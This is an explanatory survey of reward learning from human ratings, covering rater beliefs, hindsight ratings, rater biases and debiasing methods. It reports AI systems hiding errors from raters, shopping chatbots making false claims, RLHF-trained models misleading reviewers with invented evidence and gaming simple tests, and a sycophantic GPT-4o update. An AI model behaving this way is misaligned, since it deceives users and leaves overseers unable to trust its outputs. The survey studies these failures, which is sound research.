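Standard fitting failed in all four cases, while modelling the raters' beliefs led to the best policy in three. The ambiguity explains belief modelling's one failure, in the first case, where the learned values fitted the comparisons but favoured hiding errors. The second case is also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck, so only the two NumPy cases are good evidence for the method.

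A developer would know raters' beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, sufficiently small errors about beliefs cause at most proportionally small errors in the inferred values. The developer can tolerate more error in some cases than in others. In the NumPy example, the ordinary attempt stays best if the developer infers a value above 4 for a quiet success. If raters' trust is 90%, they value silence at 4.5, and dividing by any assumed level of trust gives at least 4.5. But if their trust is 10%, they value silence at 0.5, and a developer who assumed 13% would infer 3.8 and train the agent to write the long report.

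The developer can't infer the missing beliefs from the labels. Raters who value silence at 0.5 might assign a 10% chance to something worth 5 or a 50% chance to something worth 1, and they would make the same choices either way. Beliefs also vary between raters and depend on how each rater expects the system to behave. The developer also needs to know what each rater saw, which is easy to record for a log file but harder for events in the physical world.

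Raters may not have the kind of beliefs the theory requires. Nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log of several thousand lines. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the features they care about, such as whether the program works. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré look for ways to work with a less precise model of beliefs, and tentatively propose adapting a large pretrained model so that its internal representations mimic what raters believe.

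The reward model can also lack information that the rater has. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers systems that observe a user's words and clicks but not the goals and feelings behind them. The same reply can mean different things after different conversations, so a reward model that scores only the latest observation may be unable to represent what the user values.

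Developers could avoid modelling beliefs by letting raters see more, for instance by waiting until the outcome is known. In the CUDA example, showing raters the agent's commands along with the log would be enough, because they would see the instruction to hide errors. For longer tasks, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings based on complete records with many cheap ones based on partial records. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did, but getting truthful answers about things raters can't check remains an unsolved problem.

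## Ratings given before and after the outcome is known

Raters who wait for the outcome have evidence they lacked when they first judged an answer. Their impulses also have time to pass, so even raters who had all the facts from the start may judge differently later. Either change could bring a rating closer to what people want, but later judgements have their own faults.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

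*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping someone takes it away. An online platform that treats time spent as a sign of satisfaction can make the same mistake, even if its owners only want to make users happy.

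In their model, two selves share each user. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the platform at all. The impulsive self only reacts to the current item, and if that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The model has four parameters:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
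- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which they call moreishness.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise be doing in the time each item takes.

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs the reflective self W. Therefore

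expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected reflective utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the second quantity is negative, the user stays away. Suppose v = 3 and W = 1, and a platform can change its content in one of two ways.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Reflective utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
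| Longer span | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from two items to five, so you can't tell them apart by visit length, but the first cuts reflective utility by three quarters and the second more than doubles it. If the platform kept making its content more moreish, visits would grow until p reached 0.8. At that point they would last six items and provide no reflective utility, and beyond it the user would abruptly quit.

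Moreish content can still be good for people. Suppose that raising p also makes each item more valuable, so that v = 3 + 2p. Reflective utility then rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.88, where visits are longest. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the longest visits is worse for users than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos on something one short video could have explained.

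### Data that could tell the cases apart

A platform could ask users after each visit how worthwhile it was. With the longer-span content in the table, every item adds 2, so a ten-item visit is worth 20. With the moreish content, a three-item visit is worth about 2.2 on average and a ten-item visit about −1.5, because most of a long visit happens after the reflective self has lost interest. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than records of behaviour, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where behaviour is a good guide to what users value. A developer could similarly use a few later ratings to check many immediate ones.

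If visits get longer while fewer people come, the content has probably become more moreish, because users with something better to do avoid moreish content first. In the example, they stay away from moreish content once W exceeds 1.2 but keep visiting the longer-span content until W exceeds 3.

A platform could also suggest breaks. A user who is still interested will continue afterward, while one who is there only on impulse has a chance to leave. If users start adding break reminders to their own feeds as visits get longer, that too suggests they are staying longer than they want.

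Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and the evidence above doesn't establish it. Someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos and feels guilty the next morning could be correcting a mistake or applying a standard they would be happier without. The assumption is most convincing when people act on their reflective preferences in advance, for example by setting up the reminders.

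### How far ahead users have to look

Users who know that a system learns from their behaviour can try to steer it by refusing what tempts them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead users must look for this to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage, the impulsive self decides how long to engage, and the system offers whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement.

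One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that can keep people talking by affirming their feelings, even if this delays their progress. Suppose an affirming session is worth 8 to a user and a challenging one 10, but the affirming session lasts twice as long. Suppose also that enough other users really want affirmation for the chatbot to offer it by default. The user can accept the affirming session every time and get 8, or refuse it once, get nothing that time, and get 10 every time after that.

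If each session counts γ times as much as the one before it, refusing is better when 10γ is greater than 8. Shirali defines the user's effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), so this user needs a horizon of more than five sessions. In general, the horizon must exceed

value of the better option / (value of the better option − value of the tempting one).

If the affirming session were worth 9.5, the user would have to look more than 20 sessions ahead to turn it down. People who don't look that far ahead will accept it, and the system will keep offering it.

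A button for signalling disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. The user can then accept almost half of the affirming sessions and still reveal what they want, because at that rate the chatbot gets more engagement from the shorter, challenging sessions. If the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1 from the session's value, the first session is worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the required horizon falls from 5 sessions to 3.5.

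Shirali's results are theoretical and assume that users know how much each option is worth to them. A user who believes the wrong answer about the medicines has no reason to press the button, so better predictions would help that user more than self-control would.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who predict outcomes badly. An answer's usefulness depends on what the user does with it and what happens as a result. A rater who judges the answer straight away has to guess both, and the answer itself influences the guess. In Lang and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the raters couldn't see everything that had already happened.

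Liang and colleagues define an answer's foresight value as the utility a person expects from it, given what they believe after reading it. Its hindsight value is the expected utility according to a separate model of the world. In the earlier example where one user in ten has a bad reaction, a rater who believes the confident answer expects two good days worth +2 each, so its foresight value is 4, compared with 2 for the correct answer. If the separate model is accurate, the confident answer's hindsight value is −2.4, and the correct answer's is still 2.

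Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation adds two steps before the rating. A language model plays the user and decides what to do after the conversation, then a language model simulates the result. The rater sees two conversations, each with its result, and chooses between them. Training then continues as usual.

The answer can influence what the simulated user does, but not the consequences of doing it. If the confident answer persuades the user to take both medicines, the simulated reaction depends only on the medicines. Training is therefore less likely to produce answers that raise false hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that this remains true when the simulation is inaccurate, because the system being trained cannot influence the inaccuracies. But if the simulation left out the interaction between the medicines, the confident answer would still appear to turn out well.

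Even an accurate simulation can mislead if raters see only one result per conversation. In nine comparisons out of ten, the confident answer would lead to two good days, worth 4, and a Boltzmann rater with β = 1 would pick it over the correct answer 88% of the time. In the tenth, the rater would see the bad reaction and almost certainly pick the correct answer. Overall, the rater would pick the confident answer 79% of the time, even though it is much worse on average. A label records which answer did better but not by how much, so a rare disaster counts the same as any other loss. Showing raters a summary of many simulated results would help.

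### What the theorem guarantees

Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead will choose almost like one who sees everything that follows. Suppose rewards at each step vary by at most D, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the rater sees N steps of the future, the steps they don't see can change the difference in value between two conversations by at most

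γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ).

This is the sum of the largest possible differences at all the unseen steps, so the rater's log-odds can differ from those of a rater who sees every step by at most β times this sum. With γ = 0.9 and D = 2, the sum is 18 for N = 0, about 6.3 for N = 10 and about 0.09 for N = 50.

The theorem assumes that, apart from Boltzmann errors, the rater judges what they see by its true value. It covers the error from stopping too early, but not errors in the simulation or systematic errors in how people judge outcomes. The theorem therefore gives good reason to show raters more of the future, but only weak evidence that their ratings will then be right.

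### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise customers. In the main setting, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one of three options or nothing. The chatbot has a list of the products' features, which the customer can't see. The researchers trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons made by a larger language model that stood in for human raters.

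Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims. One told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although the chatbot's list didn't specify the resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on ratings given in hindsight correctly recommended a more expensive television.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, who each completed one shopping task with one of two chatbots. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as a regretted purchase.

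| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so those ratings would have given a reward model little basis for scoring the better one higher. Users' first ratings had no detectable correlation with their utility for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47), but a clear one for the other chatbot (p = 0.0005). Immediate ratings therefore seem to have been less informative about the chatbot trained on such ratings.

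In simulations, hindsight training helped even when the model used to simulate outcomes was rough. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 out of 1 but an average utility of −0.71. Hindsight training raised the utility to 0.18 when a large language model simulated the outcomes and to 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model did.

### What the experiment leaves open

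People tested the finished chatbots, but the training labels came from a language model simulating a human rater. To check the simulated ratings, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to choose between two chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the language model in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority in only 75% of scenarios would match it in all ten about 6% of the time. The majority choice also doesn't show how individuals differed.

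Liang and colleagues define "true utility" as a score for meeting a stated need at a low price. It is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The researchers gave people the requirement, so the experiment shows that hindsight helps recover an assigned preference. Buyers also gave the second rating just after learning whether their product met that requirement, which is the main thing the score measures. Hindsight might help less when people have vaguer preferences or care about several things at once.

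The raters' hindsight was also incomplete, because they learned about the product the customer bought but not about the alternatives. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer had no way of knowing this, so the purchase would have looked like a success.

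Hindsight ratings measure remembered utility, which is how good an experience seems in memory. This mattered little in a five-minute task where nobody used the product, but ratings of longer experiences could be subject to peak-end errors, in which people give too much weight to the most intense moment and the end.

### Evidence from real outcomes

Other researchers have followed people who used AI systems in their own lives, though none of the studies below trained a reward model on the outcomes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such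 distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that an AI assistant had drafted. These users frequently regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, people adopted false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, and appeared to act on them. Some lost money or damaged relationships, but most went on believing. Later ratings would probably have corrected the first group's immediate ratings but not the second's, because the second group interpreted the outcome through the same false beliefs. The researchers could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so these cases don't show how common either pattern is.

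Later measurements can also be more favourable than immediate ones. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed personal problems later said they had followed the advice. These discussions initially lowered well-being relative to the control group, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later.

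About 95% of the participants returned for the follow-up, which suggests that developers could collect enough later ratings to be useful. But a person's well-being after three weeks would be weak evidence about any one answer, because so much else affects it. People may also credit or blame the wrong advice. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* examines this problem with people who rated several AI advisers after playing games with their help.

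Seeing only an action's immediate result can make it harder to judge how much the action contributed to the final outcome. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI judges, not people, scored 2,849 actions by AI agents. When the judges saw an action's immediate result, its rank changed by an average of 1.95 places among about 17 actions per task. In a task that involved heating a mug, the judges gave low scores to going to the microwave and opening it when they had seen only the immediate results. They recognized that the heating depended on those steps only after seeing the whole task.

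Using an AI system for a long time may also change the preferences that people later judge it by. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal topics with an AI system. Those who used a sycophantic system, which tended to agree with and flatter them, became more inclined to seek advice from AI relative to friends and family than those who used a neutral one. The shift was small (0.37 points on a seven-point scale) and seemed to come partly from feeling understood. If these people rated the system after three weeks, their ratings would partly reflect preferences that using it had produced.

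## Biases found in ratings of language models, and attempts to correct them

Researchers have found that people rating language models' answers tend to pick those that are longer, sound more confident and agree with the user. Each tendency could be a mistake, where raters fail at something they are trying to do, or a taste for the feature itself. Researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone, so they also need other evidence, such as the correct answers.

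### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect of answer length at each stage of RLHF. In their three datasets, always choosing the longer answer would match 55.7% of human raters' labels on general questions, 59.6% of labels based on users' votes on technical questions, and 63.1% of labels from an automatic procedure on conversations.

The human raters therefore favoured length only slightly, but the reward model fitted to their labels favoured it strongly. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Training on this reward lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). The average reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 when Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. About 98% of the improvement therefore came from longer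 answers. That share was 73% for the conversations and 47% for the technical questions.

One experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the original system's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because they did not prefer the longest of eight answers from the original system.

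A slight tendency to favour longer answers in the labels becomes a strong one in the reward model partly because length is easy to learn. The reward models in this study had low confidence on most pairs, and their few confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that a reward model can favour length even when the labels don't. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of the labels. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were swapped, which left no information in the labels. A reward model that favours long answers is therefore weak evidence that raters do.

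When raters favour longer answers, they may well truly prefer them. Longer answers often contain more information, and Singhal and colleagues accept that optimizing for length may be legitimate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that raters gave higher scores to longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Readers who want detail would rate this way, but so would hurried raters who treat length as a sign of effort.

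### Confident answers

The evidence on confidence is clearer, because Hosking and colleagues asked raters a question that had a right answer. They told five language models to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or simply to answer. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The tone might also affect how many errors the models make, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

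| Tone of the answers | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most errors. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so chance could explain why their own figures rise down the table, but not the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers concede that they weren't strictly unbiased, but a preference for confident answers can't explain the gap either, because the crowdworkers were reporting errors, not saying which answers they liked.

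A separate group of raters scored the answers' overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Raters may like a confident tone, they may have missed errors that it hid, or better answers may sound more confident.

In another experiment, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. People who had to look for specific errors before scoring an answer gave scores that reflected those errors more closely. This suggests that raters often neglect accuracy because they don't check it, although they may also have inferred from the list of errors what the researchers thought should matter.

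### Training against hurried raters

If raters miss convincing errors, training on their labels could make such errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people judged a language model's answers to questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, with three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The researchers took the correct answers to the reading questions from groups of three to five readers who had no time limit, and checked the programs with a large set of tests.

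| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements on the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

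RLHF made people approve more outputs but hardly made the outputs more correct. In the second row, people's judgments after RLHF were less accurate than chance. The trained systems had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to try.

These were mistakes, because people earned more for accuracy and still became less accurate. The programming result is less direct evidence about labels, since the reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because it resembled how their raters checked programs. They gave nobody extra time, so the study doesn't measure how many of the mistakes more time would have prevented.

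Developers who measure their raters' reliability before training may overestimate how reliable those raters will be afterward. Raters who are right 59% of the time about the original system's answers may be right only 52% of the time about the trained system's, as in the first row.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether human labels encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They estimated how each feature affected raters' choices when the others stayed the same. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive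 features, but raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

They also had crowdworkers without internet access choose between two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions. One answer corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other argued persuasively for it. The crowdworkers usually picked the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the wrong answers didn't flatter them. Those who picked a wrong answer probably did so by mistake, because they found its argument convincing.

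The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 preferred a sycophantic answer to a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It preferred the sycophantic answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, though some of that preference may reflect a reasonable desire for an explanation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had also selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, which made these answers unusually persuasive.

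Agreeing with users is often right, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets, using a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The model's verdicts matched the majority verdict of human judges in 92% of 299 test cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the chosen answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

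| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured answers that agreed with the user much more when the user was right than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Much of the effect that Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in the same dataset could therefore be a reasonable preference for answers that confirm true claims. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user made an invalid moral claim. A voter who wrongly blames a friend for an argument may mistakenly believe the answer that takes their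 side, or may simply want sympathy, and the votes don't show which.

The three datasets also come from different people doing different tasks. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values. The effect is almost absent in Community Alignment, which suggests that a preference for agreement isn't a fixed feature of human raters.

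Even reasonable labels can produce a sycophantic system. If most users' claims are valid, raters will usually prefer answers that agree with the user, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement even when the claim is invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training. They also found sources of sycophancy other than human labels. For instance, putting a profile of the user just before the question made 14 language models agree inappropriately about seven percentage points more often.

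### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

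The usual tests did not detect the problem. Most automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation at that stage measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

It is harder to say whether the users who liked the update were making a mistake. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. This implies that users would have come to dislike the flattery. That is plausible, since immediate ratings of shopping chatbots were also poor guides to customers' later satisfaction. But OpenAI's longer account doesn't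 include later ratings from the users who had liked the update. OpenAI's case against the update rests largely on its principles for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy whether or not users enjoy it.

### Telling a mistake from a taste

When a question has a right answer, checking the facts or asking experts can show that raters made a mistake. On other questions, experts and raters may disagree only because their tastes differ. Having the same raters judge again with more time or reliable information would give better evidence, but none of the studies above did this. If a rater still picks the longer answer after reading both carefully, the choice probably reflects taste.

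An easier test is to ask the same rater the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated questions in two existing datasets. In one, a rater scored the same exchange three times. A user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, and the rater gave this 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

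Such errors don't necessarily cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The new verdicts may not be better, since a rater who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way improves reward models.

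Repeating questions reveals when a rater's judgements are inconsistent, but it misses mistakes the rater makes every time. A rater who is always misled by a confident tone will give consistent answers, and so will one who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developer meant "informative", as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

Developers could also ask raters to explain their choices, but raters may give reasons that played no part in the choice. Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two answers and then justify their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and said that they had selected it. People failed to report 91% of these swaps. One person, who had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly called Lucifer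 a planet. People couldn't see the two answers side by side at this stage, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it.

Whether a choice is a mistake can also depend on what the developer told raters to look for. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026), D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth compare RLHF to survey research and content moderation, based on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017. They note that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge disagreements, and argue that developers disclose too little about this. An outsider who finds that raters favour long answers may therefore not be able to tell whether the raters like detail or were told to reward it.

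### Reducing the weight of suspect labels

Developers can try to correct mistaken labels after collecting them. Horter and colleagues, who lower β for choices that a language model judges likely to be biased, use the formula

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where D is the estimated probability of bias, σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k determines how sharply β falls as D rises. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

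Let Δ be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a label is −log σ(βΔ), so during training each label pushes Δ upwards with a strength of

β · σ(−βΔ).

When the two answers have equal rewards, Δ is 0 and the strength is β/2, which is 0.49 for the trusted label and 0.01 for the suspect one. Even the suspect label pushes towards the answer the rater picked, so any correction has to come from other labels.

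Suppose three out of four raters pick the wrong answer about the medicines. An ordinary fit puts the wrong answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the language model gives the three wrong choices a D of 0.9 and the right one a D of 0.1, the fit instead puts the correct answer ahead by about 3.6. But if the language model gives all four choices a D of 0.9 because the question itself is misleading, the best fit puts the wrong answer ahead by 1.1/0.018, or about 61, because with a β of only 0.018, it takes a very large difference in value to explain a three-to-one majority. Training would approach this value very slowly.

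An experiment by Horter and colleagues fits this analysis. The trained system gave the correct answer 54.6% of the time when the language model judged the rater's choice itself, but 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β, when it judged only whether the question was likely to cause bias.

The main tests used two sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers about errors such as the sunk-cost fallacy. The labels were simulated and favored the biased answer three times out of four. The table shows how often the system answered correctly.

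| | Larger set (2,900 test questions) | Smaller set (21 test questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the labels | 42.4% | about 41% |
| After training with a fixed β | about 2% | 9–10% |
| After training with a varying β | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The fixed β did badly because the reward model correctly learned that biased answers usually win. Varying β made a large difference in the bigger test. In the smaller test, varying β was clearly better than fixing it, but its advantage over the untrained system could be due to chance.

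How well the method works depends on how well the language model identifies the bias. On the larger set, the method improved accuracy over a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the language model identified more than 85% of the time. For the four biases on which the language model did little better than guessing, the improvement was at most one point.

This suggests that most of the correct information came from the language model, not the raters. On the smaller set, the language model identified the biased answer in a pair 98% of the time. A developer with a model this accurate could have ignored the raters and used its choices as labels. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ, and to correct the language model on biases it tended to judge the wrong way round.

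Developers don't have known answers for matters of taste. If the language model treated every choice of a longer answer as a bias, the method would disregard the preferences of readers who wanted more detail. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This is a good defence for the sunk-cost fallacy, but not for length or sympathy, where people dispute whether the choice is a mistake.

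### Removing a feature from the reward model

Another approach is to stop the reward model from using a feature such as length, most simply by balancing the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded labels until longer and shorter answers won equally often by similar margins. For the technical questions, this removed the correlation between reward and length. The trained system wrote shorter answers, which simulated judges preferred to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

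Balancing the data worked less well elsewhere. For the general questions, the reward model's accuracy in predicting labels fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some loss was inevitable because the test labels also favoured length, but the result suggests that the reward model had learned little besides a preference for length. For the conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

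*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general method. It assumes that every answer reflects hidden factors, such as accuracy, tone and thoroughness. The developer picks a measurable attribute that shouldn't affect the reward, such as length. The method then treats any hidden factor statistically related to that attribute as spurious and the rest as genuine.

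They prove that, under some conditions, unlimited data are enough to separate the genuine factors from the spurious ones without losing any information about the genuine ones. The main condition is that the spurious factors vary with length. The proof relies on genuine factors having the same distribution among long answers as among short ones. If a summary of the answers has the same distribution at every length, it can't contain the spurious factors. The developer trains a model to produce such a summary while keeping as much other information as possible, then fits the reward model to the summary instead of the full text.

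The developer decides at the start whether length is spurious, so the method can't be used to test this. It also removes anything that tends to accompany length. If longer answers are usually more thorough, it removes thoroughness too, even if readers value it. Similarly, in the medicine example, if correct answers tend to contain more qualifications, removing a confident tone would also remove accuracy.

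Ng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for developers who don't know which features are spurious. It uses several raters, each of whom responds to only some of the factors, and recovers the factors that all the raters share. For example, if one rater responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, it recovers factors 3 and 4. The shared factors are the genuine ones only if every rater responds to every genuine factor and no spurious factor influences all the raters. Ng and colleagues point out that the method can't distinguish a spurious factor common to all raters from a genuine one. If a confident tone sways everybody who compares the answers about the medicines, but only the raters who know some pharmacology respond to accuracy, the method would keep tone and discard accuracy.

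## Whether a settled preference lies behind biased choices

Correcting a biased rating makes sense only if the rater has a preference that the bias distorts. Many psychologists think people often have no such preference until somebody asks for one, and then construct it from whatever the question brings to mind. If they are right, two ways of asking could get opposite answers, and there would be no fact about which answer is distorted.

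### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with about the same average winnings. The safer bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small prize, and the riskier one offered a lower chance of a large prize. Students chose which bet they would rather play and later priced each bet separately.

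Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who chose between two bets, each worth about 385 points on average. Bet A gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. The student chose B all three times he saw the pair, but his final prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B. A reward model fitted to his choices would score B higher, and one fitted to his prices would score A higher.

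The table shows how often each kind of reversal happened, as a share of all the pairs that students judged.

| Experiment | Students | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real money | 14 | 32.1% | 4.8% |

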